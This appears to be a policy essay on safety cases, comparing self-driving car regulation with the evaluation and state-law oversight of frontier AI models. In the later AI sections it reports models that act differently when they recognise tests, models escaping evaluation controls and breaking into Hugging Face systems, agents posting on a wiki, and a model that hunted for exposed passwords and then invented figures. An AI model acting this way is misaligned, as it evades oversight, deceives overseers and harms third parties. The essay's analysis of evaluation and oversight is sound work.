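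The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, and this bias can do more damage than any single error. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people aboard. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, had recently prepared most of its safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the safety case had missed the dangers it was meant to find and left many hazards unresolved. Those involved had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. A reviewer has to start by assuming that the system is unsafe, and needs enough time and access to investigate it on that basis.

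### From Mobileye's formula to IEEE 2846

Developers have also supplied methods for making these arguments. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driver-assistance technology that Intel was buying, published a model called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It turns ideas about careful driving into mathematics, so that a car which obeys the rules should never cause a crash. The simplest rule sets the gap to the car in front:

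safe gap = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the speed of the car behind and u is the speed of the car in front. The car behind takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at rate a during that time, then brakes at rate b or harder. The car in front brakes no harder than B.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), the response time is half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and B is 8. If the engineers assume the car behind will brake at 6 or more, the safe gap is 22 metres. If they assume only 4, perhaps because the road may be wet, it is 40 metres. The proof is equally valid in both cases, so someone has to choose the assumptions, much as someone has to choose a tolerance. A company has a commercial reason to prefer the shorter gap, since other drivers cut into long ones and the ride becomes slow and jerky.

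Intel offered RSS as a starting point for a standard, and its employee Jack Weast chaired the working group at the IEEE, the international engineers' association. The resulting standard, IEEE 2846, appeared in 2022. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model has to consider, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It leaves the values of those assumptions, which determine how cautious a car will be, to developers or to any regulator that decides to set them. Although the standard does not require RSS, Intel succeeded in making its way of framing the problem the common one.

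### UL 4600 and its author

UL 4600, a US standard for the safety cases of autonomous products, originated outside the car companies. Koopman, a co-founder of Edge Case Research, which sold safety services to developers, was the main author of the first draft. A panel that included developers, suppliers, insurers, academics and government staff then revised the draft and voted on it, and the standards organisation UL published it in 2020.

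The standard is mainly a long list of things that a safety case must address or justify omitting, including unusual pedestrians, worn sensors and mistakes by maintenance staff. It requires an independent assessment and measurements after release that would show whether an assumption was wrong. It doesn't set a passing score or prescribe a road test. Koopman had an interest here too, because a firm that sells help with safety cases gains when a standard requires them. He has since become one of the industry's most persistent critics, so it is hard to see UL 4600 as a favour to developers.

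### Waymo's comparisons with human drivers

Waymo has published more of its safety methods than most of its rivals. In 2022 it described a model of an ideal driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." In reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, Waymo's software avoided 75 percent of the collisions and the NIEON model avoided 62.5 percent. The model is a stricter benchmark than an average driver, but Waymo designed it, chose the crashes and ran the simulations.

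Results from public roads are harder to arrange in advance. In 2025 Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's crash rates over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January of that year, with human crash rates on similar streets in the same cities. They found 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians. By September 2025 the total had reached 127 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 percent. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo staff, had earlier found 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Insurance claims are useful evidence because Waymo doesn't decide whether an injured person files one.

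Errors in the benchmark are unlikely to explain differences this large. One likely error would make Waymo look worse by comparison. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60 percent of human crashes and 25 percent of injuries may go unreported, whereas a robotaxi records almost everything that happens to it.

Deaths are harder to compare because they are rare. At the national rate, human drivers would cover 127 million miles without a death about one time in four. The comparison also depends on which deaths are counted. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed a man in another car. A count of fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles includes this one, although it is not evidence of how well Waymo's software drives.

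A low average crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times that school year, including after a software update meant to fix the problem. Waymo then issued a recall. No child was hurt, so the crash statistics did not change. The driverless results also could not have helped a regulator decide whether to let Waymo start, because they did not exist until it had started. That first decision has to rest on a safety case or something like it.

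### What the UN rules of June 2026 require

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. One text, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries where an authority approves a model before sale, as in the EU. The other, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority reviews the safety case under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor may do so under the Global Technical Regulation.

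The manufacturer must run a safety management system, which is the staff, procedures and audits it uses to control risk from design until the last car is retired. It must also write a safety case showing that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as well as a competent and careful human. The evidence comes from simulation, track tests and public roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. After release it must monitor the cars and report safety problems, and each car must carry a recorder, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*.

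At the WP.29 session in March 2026, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The session record is in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum. The manufacturer therefore proposes most of the method and much of what counts as a good enough result, and the authority decides whether it is convinced. The authority can also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks UN vehicle rules, would let the assessor choose scenarios inside, at the edge of or outside the manufacturer's declared conditions.

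Manufacturers even partly define the human driver their vehicles are compared with. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the groups working on the guidance discussed text in July 2026 under which manufacturers would explain how they determine and apply the concept of a competent and careful driver. One company could submit a model like NIEON and another a driver who reacts more slowly, and an authority that sees only one application at a time might not notice the difference.

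Countries have six months to object to Regulation No. 185, according to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July. Unless more than a fifth of them object, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect in about a month. Under the Global Technical Regulation, each country decides what to put into its own law. China has already gone further with a mandatory national standard, which GlobalAutoRegs dates to 30 July 2026 and which applies to new models from July 2027. China's delegate said in January that the standard would follow the UN draft but add more detailed provisions.

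### What the manufacturers asked for

OICA, the international manufacturers' organisation, promoted this general approach for eight years. Its *Proposal for the Future Certification of Automated/Autonomous Driving Systems* (2018) set out three "pillars". *Harmonization* (Fontaine, 2019), a slide deck for OICA, describes them as an audit (including simulation), physical tests on a track, and a drive on public roads. The road drive was partly meant to show that nobody had optimised the car for specific test scenarios. A UN task force on testing appears to have based its work on these pillars, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Task Force on Automated Vehicle Testing (TFAV)*. *Certification of Automated Vehicles* (2021), by OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA, added a certified management system and scenario tests that could be virtual or physical.

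OICA also pushed for faster progress. It asked for a certification scheme in its *Automated driving systems regulatory roadmap* (2022), and the American co-chair of one working group replied that the group did not expect to be writing rules by 2024. In January 2023 OICA and CLEPA asked again for a plan of action in their *Planning of next step in order to achieve the "Roadmap 2025" target* (2023). Canada, China, the European Commission, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States led the drafting group when it started in 2024. UNECE's *Vehicle automation* (2023) shows that OICA, the engineering society SAE International, and an American and a Japanese automotive body provided the secretariat.

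The adopted rules closely resemble the proposals. When the draft cleared its working party in January 2026, OICA's representative welcomed it as the "ADS certification basis". After adoption, CLEPA's *Shaping the standard* said that CLEPA's experts had "helped engineer" the framework. This is good evidence that the industry influenced the rules, but it is weak evidence of capture, because governments had their own reasons to choose a safety case. Nobody had a fixed test that would cover driving in general. The European Union had also adopted rules in 2022 that required a safety management system and checks on virtual tools, though OICA's first proposals predate them.

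Some individual requests failed. In October 2025 OICA and CLEPA proposed letting manufacturers use the safety case, instead of following the existing stability rules, to show that a vehicle stays stable in a skid, and they submitted a further paper on 19 December, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *WP.29 Regulatory Project*. The proposal would have let manufacturers replace an established physical test with an argument. A month later the working party approved a proposal to delete the draft provisions that allowed this for braking and stability control, according to UNECE's *Screening for ADS vehicles* (2026), so the fixed stability test stayed in place.

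OICA made a more successful request in December 2025, when it proposed clarifying which data manufacturers must keep from validating their simulations. The drafting group agreed on a text but left it out of the draft, apparently by accident. In May 2026 the working party's experts noticed the omission and prepared revisions, according to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). The drafters had therefore agreed to the change months earlier, although it might look like a late concession to industry to someone who compared only the April and June versions.

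Most of the other late changes corrected numbering and wording, and industry was not the only party to obtain one. The European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, joined the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and Canada in requesting a one-word change to the rule on where a person taking over the car must look. The drafting group accepted it, and the change appears in UNECE's *ADS* (2026). Sentient Futures, a campaign group, asked for animals to count as road users. Some experts wondered whether cars would then have to respond to insects, and the working party postponed the question to a later meeting.

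The guidance that explains the rules includes a passage on "sufficient" testing of what the car does when it can no longer drive safely. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed a version of this passage without the earlier references to numbers of test users and statistical methods for choosing them. In another passage, the Commission encouraged manufacturers to justify the number of participants with calculations. Neither version would give an authority a minimum number to enforce.

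### The United States and Britain

American manufacturers certify their vehicles to federal standards that must by law be objective, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate and order recalls after sale. The US delegation supported the UN rules, but the law firm Sidley, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, considers it almost certain that the country won't copy them into its own regulations. On 31 July 2026 NHTSA instead opened a year-long consultation on voluntary guidance that may include a chapter on the safety case. The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework.

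NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) asked the American public about the UN draft. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers and self-driving companies in the US, supported adoption but raised at least 18 pages of objections. It complained that nobody can measure "a competent and careful human driver" and asked for objective criteria. It also found the simulation requirements too prescriptive, because in places they extend to the qualifications of individual staff, and wanted manufacturers to decide how to meet the safety goals. It argued that an independent reviewer should be allowed to work for the manufacturer, and opposed any review that a company must pass before release.

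The objections have some merit, since a vague standard is hard to comply with and a list of employees' qualifications doesn't show that a simulator is accurate. But accepting all of them would leave NHTSA to rely on audits, documents and what happens on the road. The Alliance argues that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth that the UN text expects. That may well be true, but regulators could equally respond by hiring engineers instead of dropping the assessment.

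Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves more of the decision to the government, which must issue a statement of safety principles after consulting businesses, road users and road safety groups. The principles must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. An authorised company, rather than the person in the driving seat, is responsible for how the vehicle drives. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to withhold safety information from the regulator or to provide false or misleading safety information, and senior managers can go to prison.

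A safety case depends on the developer disclosing bad results, and without a serious penalty, a company may be better off withholding them. After the October 2023 crash, California's regulator suspended Cruise's permits and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information, because officials had not at first learned that the taxi dragged the woman. Britain plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how willing prosecutors will be to use it.

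### Flexibility and its critics

Supporters of flexible rules argue that a fixed test would suit some designs and exclude others that are just as safe. A bus on a single route and a taxi in a crowded city need different evidence. The technology also changes while committees are drafting a test. In some newer systems, called end-to-end, a single AI model does everything from interpreting the camera images to choosing how to steer. A test written for older designs might check components that such a car doesn't have.

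Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University and a former safety adviser to NHTSA, doubts that developers' assurances are enough. She told a US Senate committee in 2016 that companies were rushing out systems that were "absolutely not ready for widespread deployment", and called for the government to require evidence-based tests. She has since argued that neural networks fail in ways that are hard to predict and do not reason under uncertainty as people do. If she is right, a safety case is weakest where it claims to cover the situations that matter, because developers can't list failures they haven't imagined. Waymo's injury record suggests that a system can have such failures and still be no more dangerous than human drivers overall, but it doesn't show that other companies' software is safe.

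End-to-end systems strengthen her objection. Japan, which supports their development, told the UN drafting group in October 2026 that these systems' decisions are hard to inspect, that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. A reviewer can't easily challenge an argument about how the car makes decisions if the developer doesn't know either.

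Koopman accepts safety cases but not the freedom companies want in writing them. He has long urged NHTSA to require companies to follow the safety standards their own industry helped to write, including UL 4600. The Alliance replies that rules about process depend on the judgement of whoever carries them out and don't establish a minimum level of safety. Koopman also objects to using the average crash rate as the only test of whether a car is safe enough. A fleet could halve total deaths and still kill more pedestrians than human drivers do, and most people would not accept that fewer passenger deaths make up for the extra pedestrian deaths.

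A regulator can partly address both criticisms without abandoning the safety case. It can keep fixed tests where good ones exist, as the UN working party did for stability, and choose its own confirmatory scenarios without announcing them. It can also treat the approval as provisional. The motoring federation FIA, in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), calls operational experience the true test of these systems and wants the rules to change as evidence accumulates.

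In September 2026, British officials listed requirements in Regulation No. 185 for which the text gives no specific way to assess compliance. A UN group has until January 2029 to propose amendments. A separate workshop will discuss how countries apply the rules in the meantime and may send proposals to the group. Its joint secretaries are OICA and the TÜV Association, which represents testing companies.

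## Judging an AI evaluation offered as proof of safety

The safety case for an AI model usually rests on evaluations, but developers often don't explain why a score supports a claim about safety. *Validating Claims About AI*, a guide for policymakers from Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. A regulator's reviewer also has to ask whether the testers used the model's full capabilities, who chose the tasks and the passing result, which results the developer left out, and whether the model will behave the same way outside the test.

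A developer might claim that its model gives untrained people no meaningful help in making a dangerous virus. The cheapest evidence for this claim would be a benchmark of written questions about virology. Leading models already outperform experts on some of these benchmarks, but a novice with the right answers may still fail in the laboratory, for example by contaminating the cells. A more direct test would put novices in a laboratory and count how many succeed with and without AI.

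### A trial with 153 novices

In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. All participants had four hours of training in using AI but none in biology. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

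The main outcome was success at three core tasks: keeping human cells alive and multiplying, assembling two rings of DNA, and using cells and DNA to produce a virus. The virus was harmless and is common in gene therapy, but the tasks resemble the steps for building a dangerous virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
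|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24–2.62 |
| Cell culture, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Cell culture, regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Core tasks, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.32 | 95% interval 0.69–2.35 |
| A typical task, pooled estimate | – | – | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74–2.62 |

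The ratio is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it. P is the probability of a difference at least this favourable to AI if AI had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when P is below 0.05. P was 0.759 for the main outcome. The result for regular attenders is significant, but it excludes people who dropped out, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

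The pooled estimates come from a statistical model that combines all five tasks in the trial, including pipetting and measuring RNA. Hong and colleagues added the model after they saw how few people had finished, so its estimates deserve less weight than the outcome they had registered in advance. The estimates do fit the other signs of a modest benefit. A larger share of the AI group completed 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and the AI group succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner.

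### Harms that a non-significant result does not rule out

A developer could truthfully write that AI made no significant difference to the main outcome, but that would not establish its claim of safety. The interval runs up to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI raising the success rate from 6.6 percent to about 17 percent. They are also compatible with AI reducing it to under 2 percent.

The researchers had planned for much higher success rates, about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. With so few successes, the trial could easily miss a real effect. If AI had doubled the odds of success, raising the rate from 6.6 to about 12 percent, the trial would have had only a 36 percent chance of producing a significant result.

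If a regulator accepted "no significant difference" as proof of safety, developers would have an incentive to run small trials, because a trial with ten people almost never finds a significant difference. The regulator should instead decide beforehand what increase it would tolerate, and require the whole confidence interval to lie below that. Drug regulators already use this approach when a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an old one. The 2025 trial would pass if the regulator tolerated a threefold increase, but fail if it tolerated only a 1.5-fold increase. A trial would need roughly 1,100 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 10 percent.

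An average can also miss the people who pose the most risk. If one novice in 1,000 could make a virus only with AI's help, a group of 77 would include no such person about 93 percent of the time. Even if none of the 77 were such a person, the rate among novices could still be nearly 4 percent.

The design also leaves out other harms. Hong and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the DNA fragments, so they did not measure whether AI helps people obtain either. Participants could attempt the tasks separately and did not have to combine them into one project. They were also novices working alone. A trained biologist might get much more out of the same models because he or she could better recognize a wrong answer.

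### Whether the model was at full strength

Testers who fail to get something dangerous out of a model may not have tried hard enough. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) therefore treats test results as a lower bound on a model's abilities, and argues that a misuse evaluation works only if the testers are better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. The number of attempts alone makes a large difference. If a model solves a task on 5 percent of attempts and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries once will probably record a failure, but someone who tries 50 times has a 92 percent chance of at least one success.

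A reviewer should therefore ask how many attempts the testers made, what tools they gave the model, and whether they switched off its safeguards. The novice trial does well on safeguards, because the models ran without the safety classifiers that detect dangerous requests. It does less well on users' skill, because forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, although judging the health of cells is largely visual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

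More use might not have helped these participants, since those who used AI more were no more successful at cell culture. But participants chose how much to use it, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions, so the comparison can't establish what better-trained users would have achieved.

The trial also used mid-2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the trial ended. The AI group struggled most visibly with assembling DNA, because the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology already make far fewer such errors. A model that no longer made them could remove the obstacle that stopped most participants, so the small effect found in 2025 is poor evidence about the models of December 2026. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their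 result as a worst-case estimate.

A finding that AI models gave novices little help becomes weaker evidence of safety as models improve. If a trial had shown that mid-2025 models helped novices a great deal, the result would still be a reason to worry about today's more capable models. A regulator that accepts a finding of little help should therefore specify the model's version and an expiry date in the context of use.

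### Who chose the tasks and the threshold

Active Site, a research organisation, ran the novice trial, and no AI company decided the outcome. But one of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include all three companies whose models the participants used. The researchers consulted the funders on parts of the design but gave them no authority over it. Two funders, including the Forum, each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. There was a legitimate reason for the board, since a paper about making viruses might help someone who intends harm, but a reviewer should know who sat on it.

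The researchers limited anyone's ability to skew the result, including their own, by registering the main outcome before participants began and the analysis plan before learning who was in which group. They also reported changes to the study, such as introducing on the second day an easier pipetting standard for moving on to later tasks, because so few people had met the original one.

Most evaluations have much less separation between developer and tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) states that AI safety claims still rely entirely on evaluations that companies produce or on outside assessors they select. The novice trial shows that "entirely" is an overstatement, but the description fits much of what reaches regulators.

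Choosing the threshold is even harder when people disagree about what counts as harm. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Between Rigor and Reality*, interviewed five people who build safety benchmarks. One had asked clinicians to label harmful answers about mental health and found it extremely difficult to get them to agree, even after training and several rounds of labelling. Another thought a benchmark should record such disagreements because ideas about stereotypes, for instance, differ between countries. If a developer keeps only the questions on which its labellers agree, its model can score well without being tested on the contested cases. A reviewer can ask who the labellers were and what happened to the questions they disagreed about.

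### Results that the developer left out

The public learned of Meta's 27 private variants because outside researchers looked for them. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) showed that a few companies could withdraw Chatbot Arena scores they did not want. If 27 variants are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the best score will on average be about two standard deviations too high. Meta's variants probably also differed in quality, so part of the winner's lead may have been genuine, but a reader who saw only the winning score could not tell how much. The version Meta entered publicly was also tuned for conversation and differed from the one people could download.

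*The Benchmark Ceiling* gives a simple formula for what such a score contains:

score = true quality + bias + noise / validity

Validity here is how well the questions separate the best current models from each other, and it falls as models become too capable for the questions. Bias includes tuning the model to suit the test and contamination, which occurs when test questions leak into a model's training data. A developer can reduce noise by asking more questions of the same kind, but this doesn't reduce bias, so a very precise score can still be wrong.

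Keeping test questions secret helps prevent contamination. One benchmark builder interviewed by Li and colleagues considered a question valid only until its author had shared it with anyone. *The Benchmark Ceiling* therefore recommends keeping questions secret and publishing the procedures. Keeping questions secret does not justify hiding how many versions a developer tested or which runs it discarded. A regulator could require a list of both, registered before testing begins.

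The same interviews suggest that the published scores may matter little inside companies. Four of the five interviewees worked in industry and described safety evaluations that used red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), user logs and complaints, but not published benchmarks. One suspected that companies promote benchmarks partly as public relations. Only one of the five had kept a published benchmark up to date.

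Li and colleagues recruited only five people, through professional contacts and social media, and such a sample can't represent an industry. The five worked mainly on mental health, bias and toxicity, so teams that test for biological or hacking risks may work differently. But Li and colleagues also cite earlier research in which practitioners preferred internal tests that they rarely shared. If that is common, a regulator who receives only benchmark scores is seeing results that the developer does not rely on.

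### Models that recognise tests

A complete and honest set of results can still mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Developers discuss this problem in recent system cards, the reports they publish with new models. They may search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, or compare its behaviour in more and less realistic scenarios. Neither method is reliable. For example, a model can recognise a test without writing that it has.

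Suppose a model would break its instructions in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and always follows them in those. Testers will measure a rate of 0.2 percent, and more tests of the same kind will make them more confident in that wrong figure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognise emissions tests, but a model may learn to recognise tests during training without anyone intending it.

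Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need to inspect a model's internal workings because models may recognise when they are being tested. Researchers can, for example, suppress the internal signals associated with recognising a test and see whether the model then behaves worse. Apollo wants a larger role for evaluators like itself, but its reasoning is sound, because behaviour alone can't distinguish a safe model from one that behaves well only because it suspects a test.

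Even if a model never notices it is being tested, the conditions it meets in use may be very different from those in the test. Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, report that many existing evaluation practices suit AI agents poorly because agents act on their own over long periods. The timing of a test also matters. Outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. In 2026, OpenAI models undergoing evaluation escaped their intended controls and broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version could not have caught this because it happened much earlier in development.

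### Checking results against incidents

Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) want AI systems to be evaluated continually instead of in one-off tests, and argue that US law on performance measurement and government purchasing already gives agencies the authority for this. Much of what outsiders know about AI models in use comes from incidents, which they rely largely on developers to report.

In early September 2026, outside researchers reported that AI agents had written roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged the agents were its own and that it had not disclosed the episode. OpenAI had signed an EU code of practice with deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but the episode did not clearly fit either category,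 according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six incident reports. Misalignment here means a model pursues something its developer or user did not want. In one case, a model looking for public financial data searched for exposed passwords to online services, failed to get the data and made up the figures. In another, models uploaded a workbook to a public website so that other agents could fetch it, despite instructions to use only local files.

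Any OpenAI employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then assign it to a track. Fried and Sabin (2026) report in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company promises to publish within six business days if a case is ready for disclosure, and within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties will take longer, though OpenAI may issue an early notice. Employees who are overruled by colleagues can appeal to senior leadership. According to *OpenAI调整安全问题披露机制* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻, a case need not have caused harm or be part of a pattern, and OpenAI may publish before it fully understands what happened.

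These reports are useful to a reviewer even though OpenAI warns that they don't show how often its models misbehave. If a developer claims that its model never uploads files without permission, one incident disproves the claim. But checking a claim that this happens in fewer than one task in 10,000 requires the total number of tasks and some assurance that the company noticed most of the failures. Waymo's crash figures could be divided by miles driven, but OpenAI's six reports give no comparable total.

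The main objection to the framework is that it is voluntary. OpenAI decides what counts as misalignment, which track a case goes on, and when legal or security reasons justify delay, and it can change the rules. The wiki episode involved a third party, so it would probably have gone on the slowest track, which has no fixed deadline. Regulators did not have to rely on carmakers' discretion for fuel data, because the law requires a monitor in every new car.

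Kai Chen, who leads research on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that no industry-wide framework existed and that the company hoped to inform "shared standards and regulations". OpenAI also wants to work out more objective criteria with other developers, researchers and regulators. A company's own practice can become the default this way, as some of the experts told Wei and colleagues in interviews. Voluntary disclosure is still much better than none, and a regulator could keep the low threshold for reporting while setting the definitions and deadlines itself.

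### Are developers' own tests the most demanding?

Developers can reply that outsiders underrate their testing. They have the model for months, can test versions without safeguards, and can search training records that outsiders can't see. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that outside evaluators often get limited access and little information and time, which makes their tests less rigorous. One industry interviewee told Li and colleagues that internal evaluation "constantly adapts", whereas most of the published benchmarks in the study had not changed. Several of OpenAI's six incidents happened during training, so an outsider with access only to the finished model could not have seen them.

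The reply is probably right about many internal tests, which is a good reason for a regulator to ask for them instead of accepting only benchmark scores. But if only the developer can see a demanding test, the regulator has little more than the developer's word. Outsiders also find things that developers miss or keep quiet about, as they did with the wiki.

One approach is to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and in September 2026 the leaders of several AI companies committed to giving them access like an employee's. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* supports this because many risks depend on how a developer uses and supervises its models internally. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the results are useful. Independence is part of the answer, and AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*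 (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators keep full editorial control.

Evaluators also need something definite to check. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that they try to verify or disprove each of the developer's safety claims. It warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack resources or nobody acts on their findings. If a developer claims that its monitoring system catches agents that upload files without permission, an evaluator could plant 100 such uploads among ordinary work, without warning the monitoring team, and count how many the system flags. The developer would still choose which claims to make, so a reviewer should also look for claims it left out.

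## Laws that take developers' own safety frameworks as evidence

An outside evaluator who wants to test a developer's safety claims will find them mainly in the developer's safety framework. Companies began publishing these frameworks voluntarily in 2023. California has required the largest developers to write their own since January 2026, and New York will do the same from January 2027.

### From company policy to state law

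Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy mainly promised that if tests showed a model had reached a certain level of dangerous ability, the company would hold the model back, and if necessary stop training stronger ones, until the company had suitable safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, had helped to develop the idea. OpenAI published a similar framework that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. At a summit in Seoul later that month, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish frameworks and to set their own thresholds for intolerable risk.

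California's first attempt at a law, SB 1047, was stricter. It would have prohibited releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk, and would have created a state board to issue guidance. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that it imposed stringent standards on large models even when they performed basic functions. He then convened a group of experts. Their report led to a narrower bill, SB 53, which he signed in September 2025.

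When it endorsed SB 53, Anthropic (2025) wrote that the requirements "would formalize practices that Anthropic and many other frontier AI companies already follow", and said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had similar approaches. In the Act's findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legislature also called published frameworks "an industry best practice" that the major developers had already established, but added that some developers report too little to protect the public.

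Anthropic had proposed a law of this kind two months earlier, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025), dated 7 July. It asked for a public framework like its own scaling policy, a report on each new model and a ban on lying about compliance. SB 53 contains all three. Anthropic also suggested a revenue cutoff of around $100 million, and nine days later a committee of the California Assembly proposed adding the same figure to the bill.

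The match is suggestive, but there are other explanations. The 8 July version of SB 53, dated a day after Anthropic's proposal, already required a framework and a report on each model. SB 1047 had also used $100 million, as a minimum training cost. Advocacy groups, not developers, sponsored SB 53, and its final cutoff is $500 million.

New York followed California when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes how California's wording replaced much of the original text. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. Both laws may face a federal challenge. Davis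 Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that President Trump has ordered agencies to contest state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome" national standard.

### What SB 53 lost between July and September

Readers can follow individual requirements through the drafts by comparing two analyses by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The first describes the bill as of July 2025, and the second, *SB 53* (2025), describes the near-final text as of September.

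| Subject | July bill | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for catastrophic risk | Testing procedures "in specific detail" | How the developer approaches thresholds and assessments |
| Repeating the assessments | How far outsiders could reproduce them | No requirement |
| Outside testers | Their access, their independence and any limits on what they could disclose | The extent of their involvement |
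| Releasing a model that would pose a catastrophic risk | The developer's reasons | No requirement |
| Risks from internal use | Published assessments | Confidential summaries for the state |

Most of the dropped items would have helped outsiders judge the quality of a test. A reader of the final documents can learn that an outside evaluator took part, but may not learn that the evaluator had three days and could not publish. The legislature also dropped a plan for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. In the summer, it did add one useful requirement, suggested in the committee's July analysis, that developers describe their capability thresholds.

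According to the committee's September analysis, the legislature narrowed the bill to address "opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business associations wanted amendments. This is good evidence that industry opposition weakened the law, though the analysis doesn't link specific deletions to specific groups. Developers also didn't all want the same thing. In its endorsement, Anthropic said the law should require more detail about tests and safeguards.

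### How a company's promise becomes enforceable

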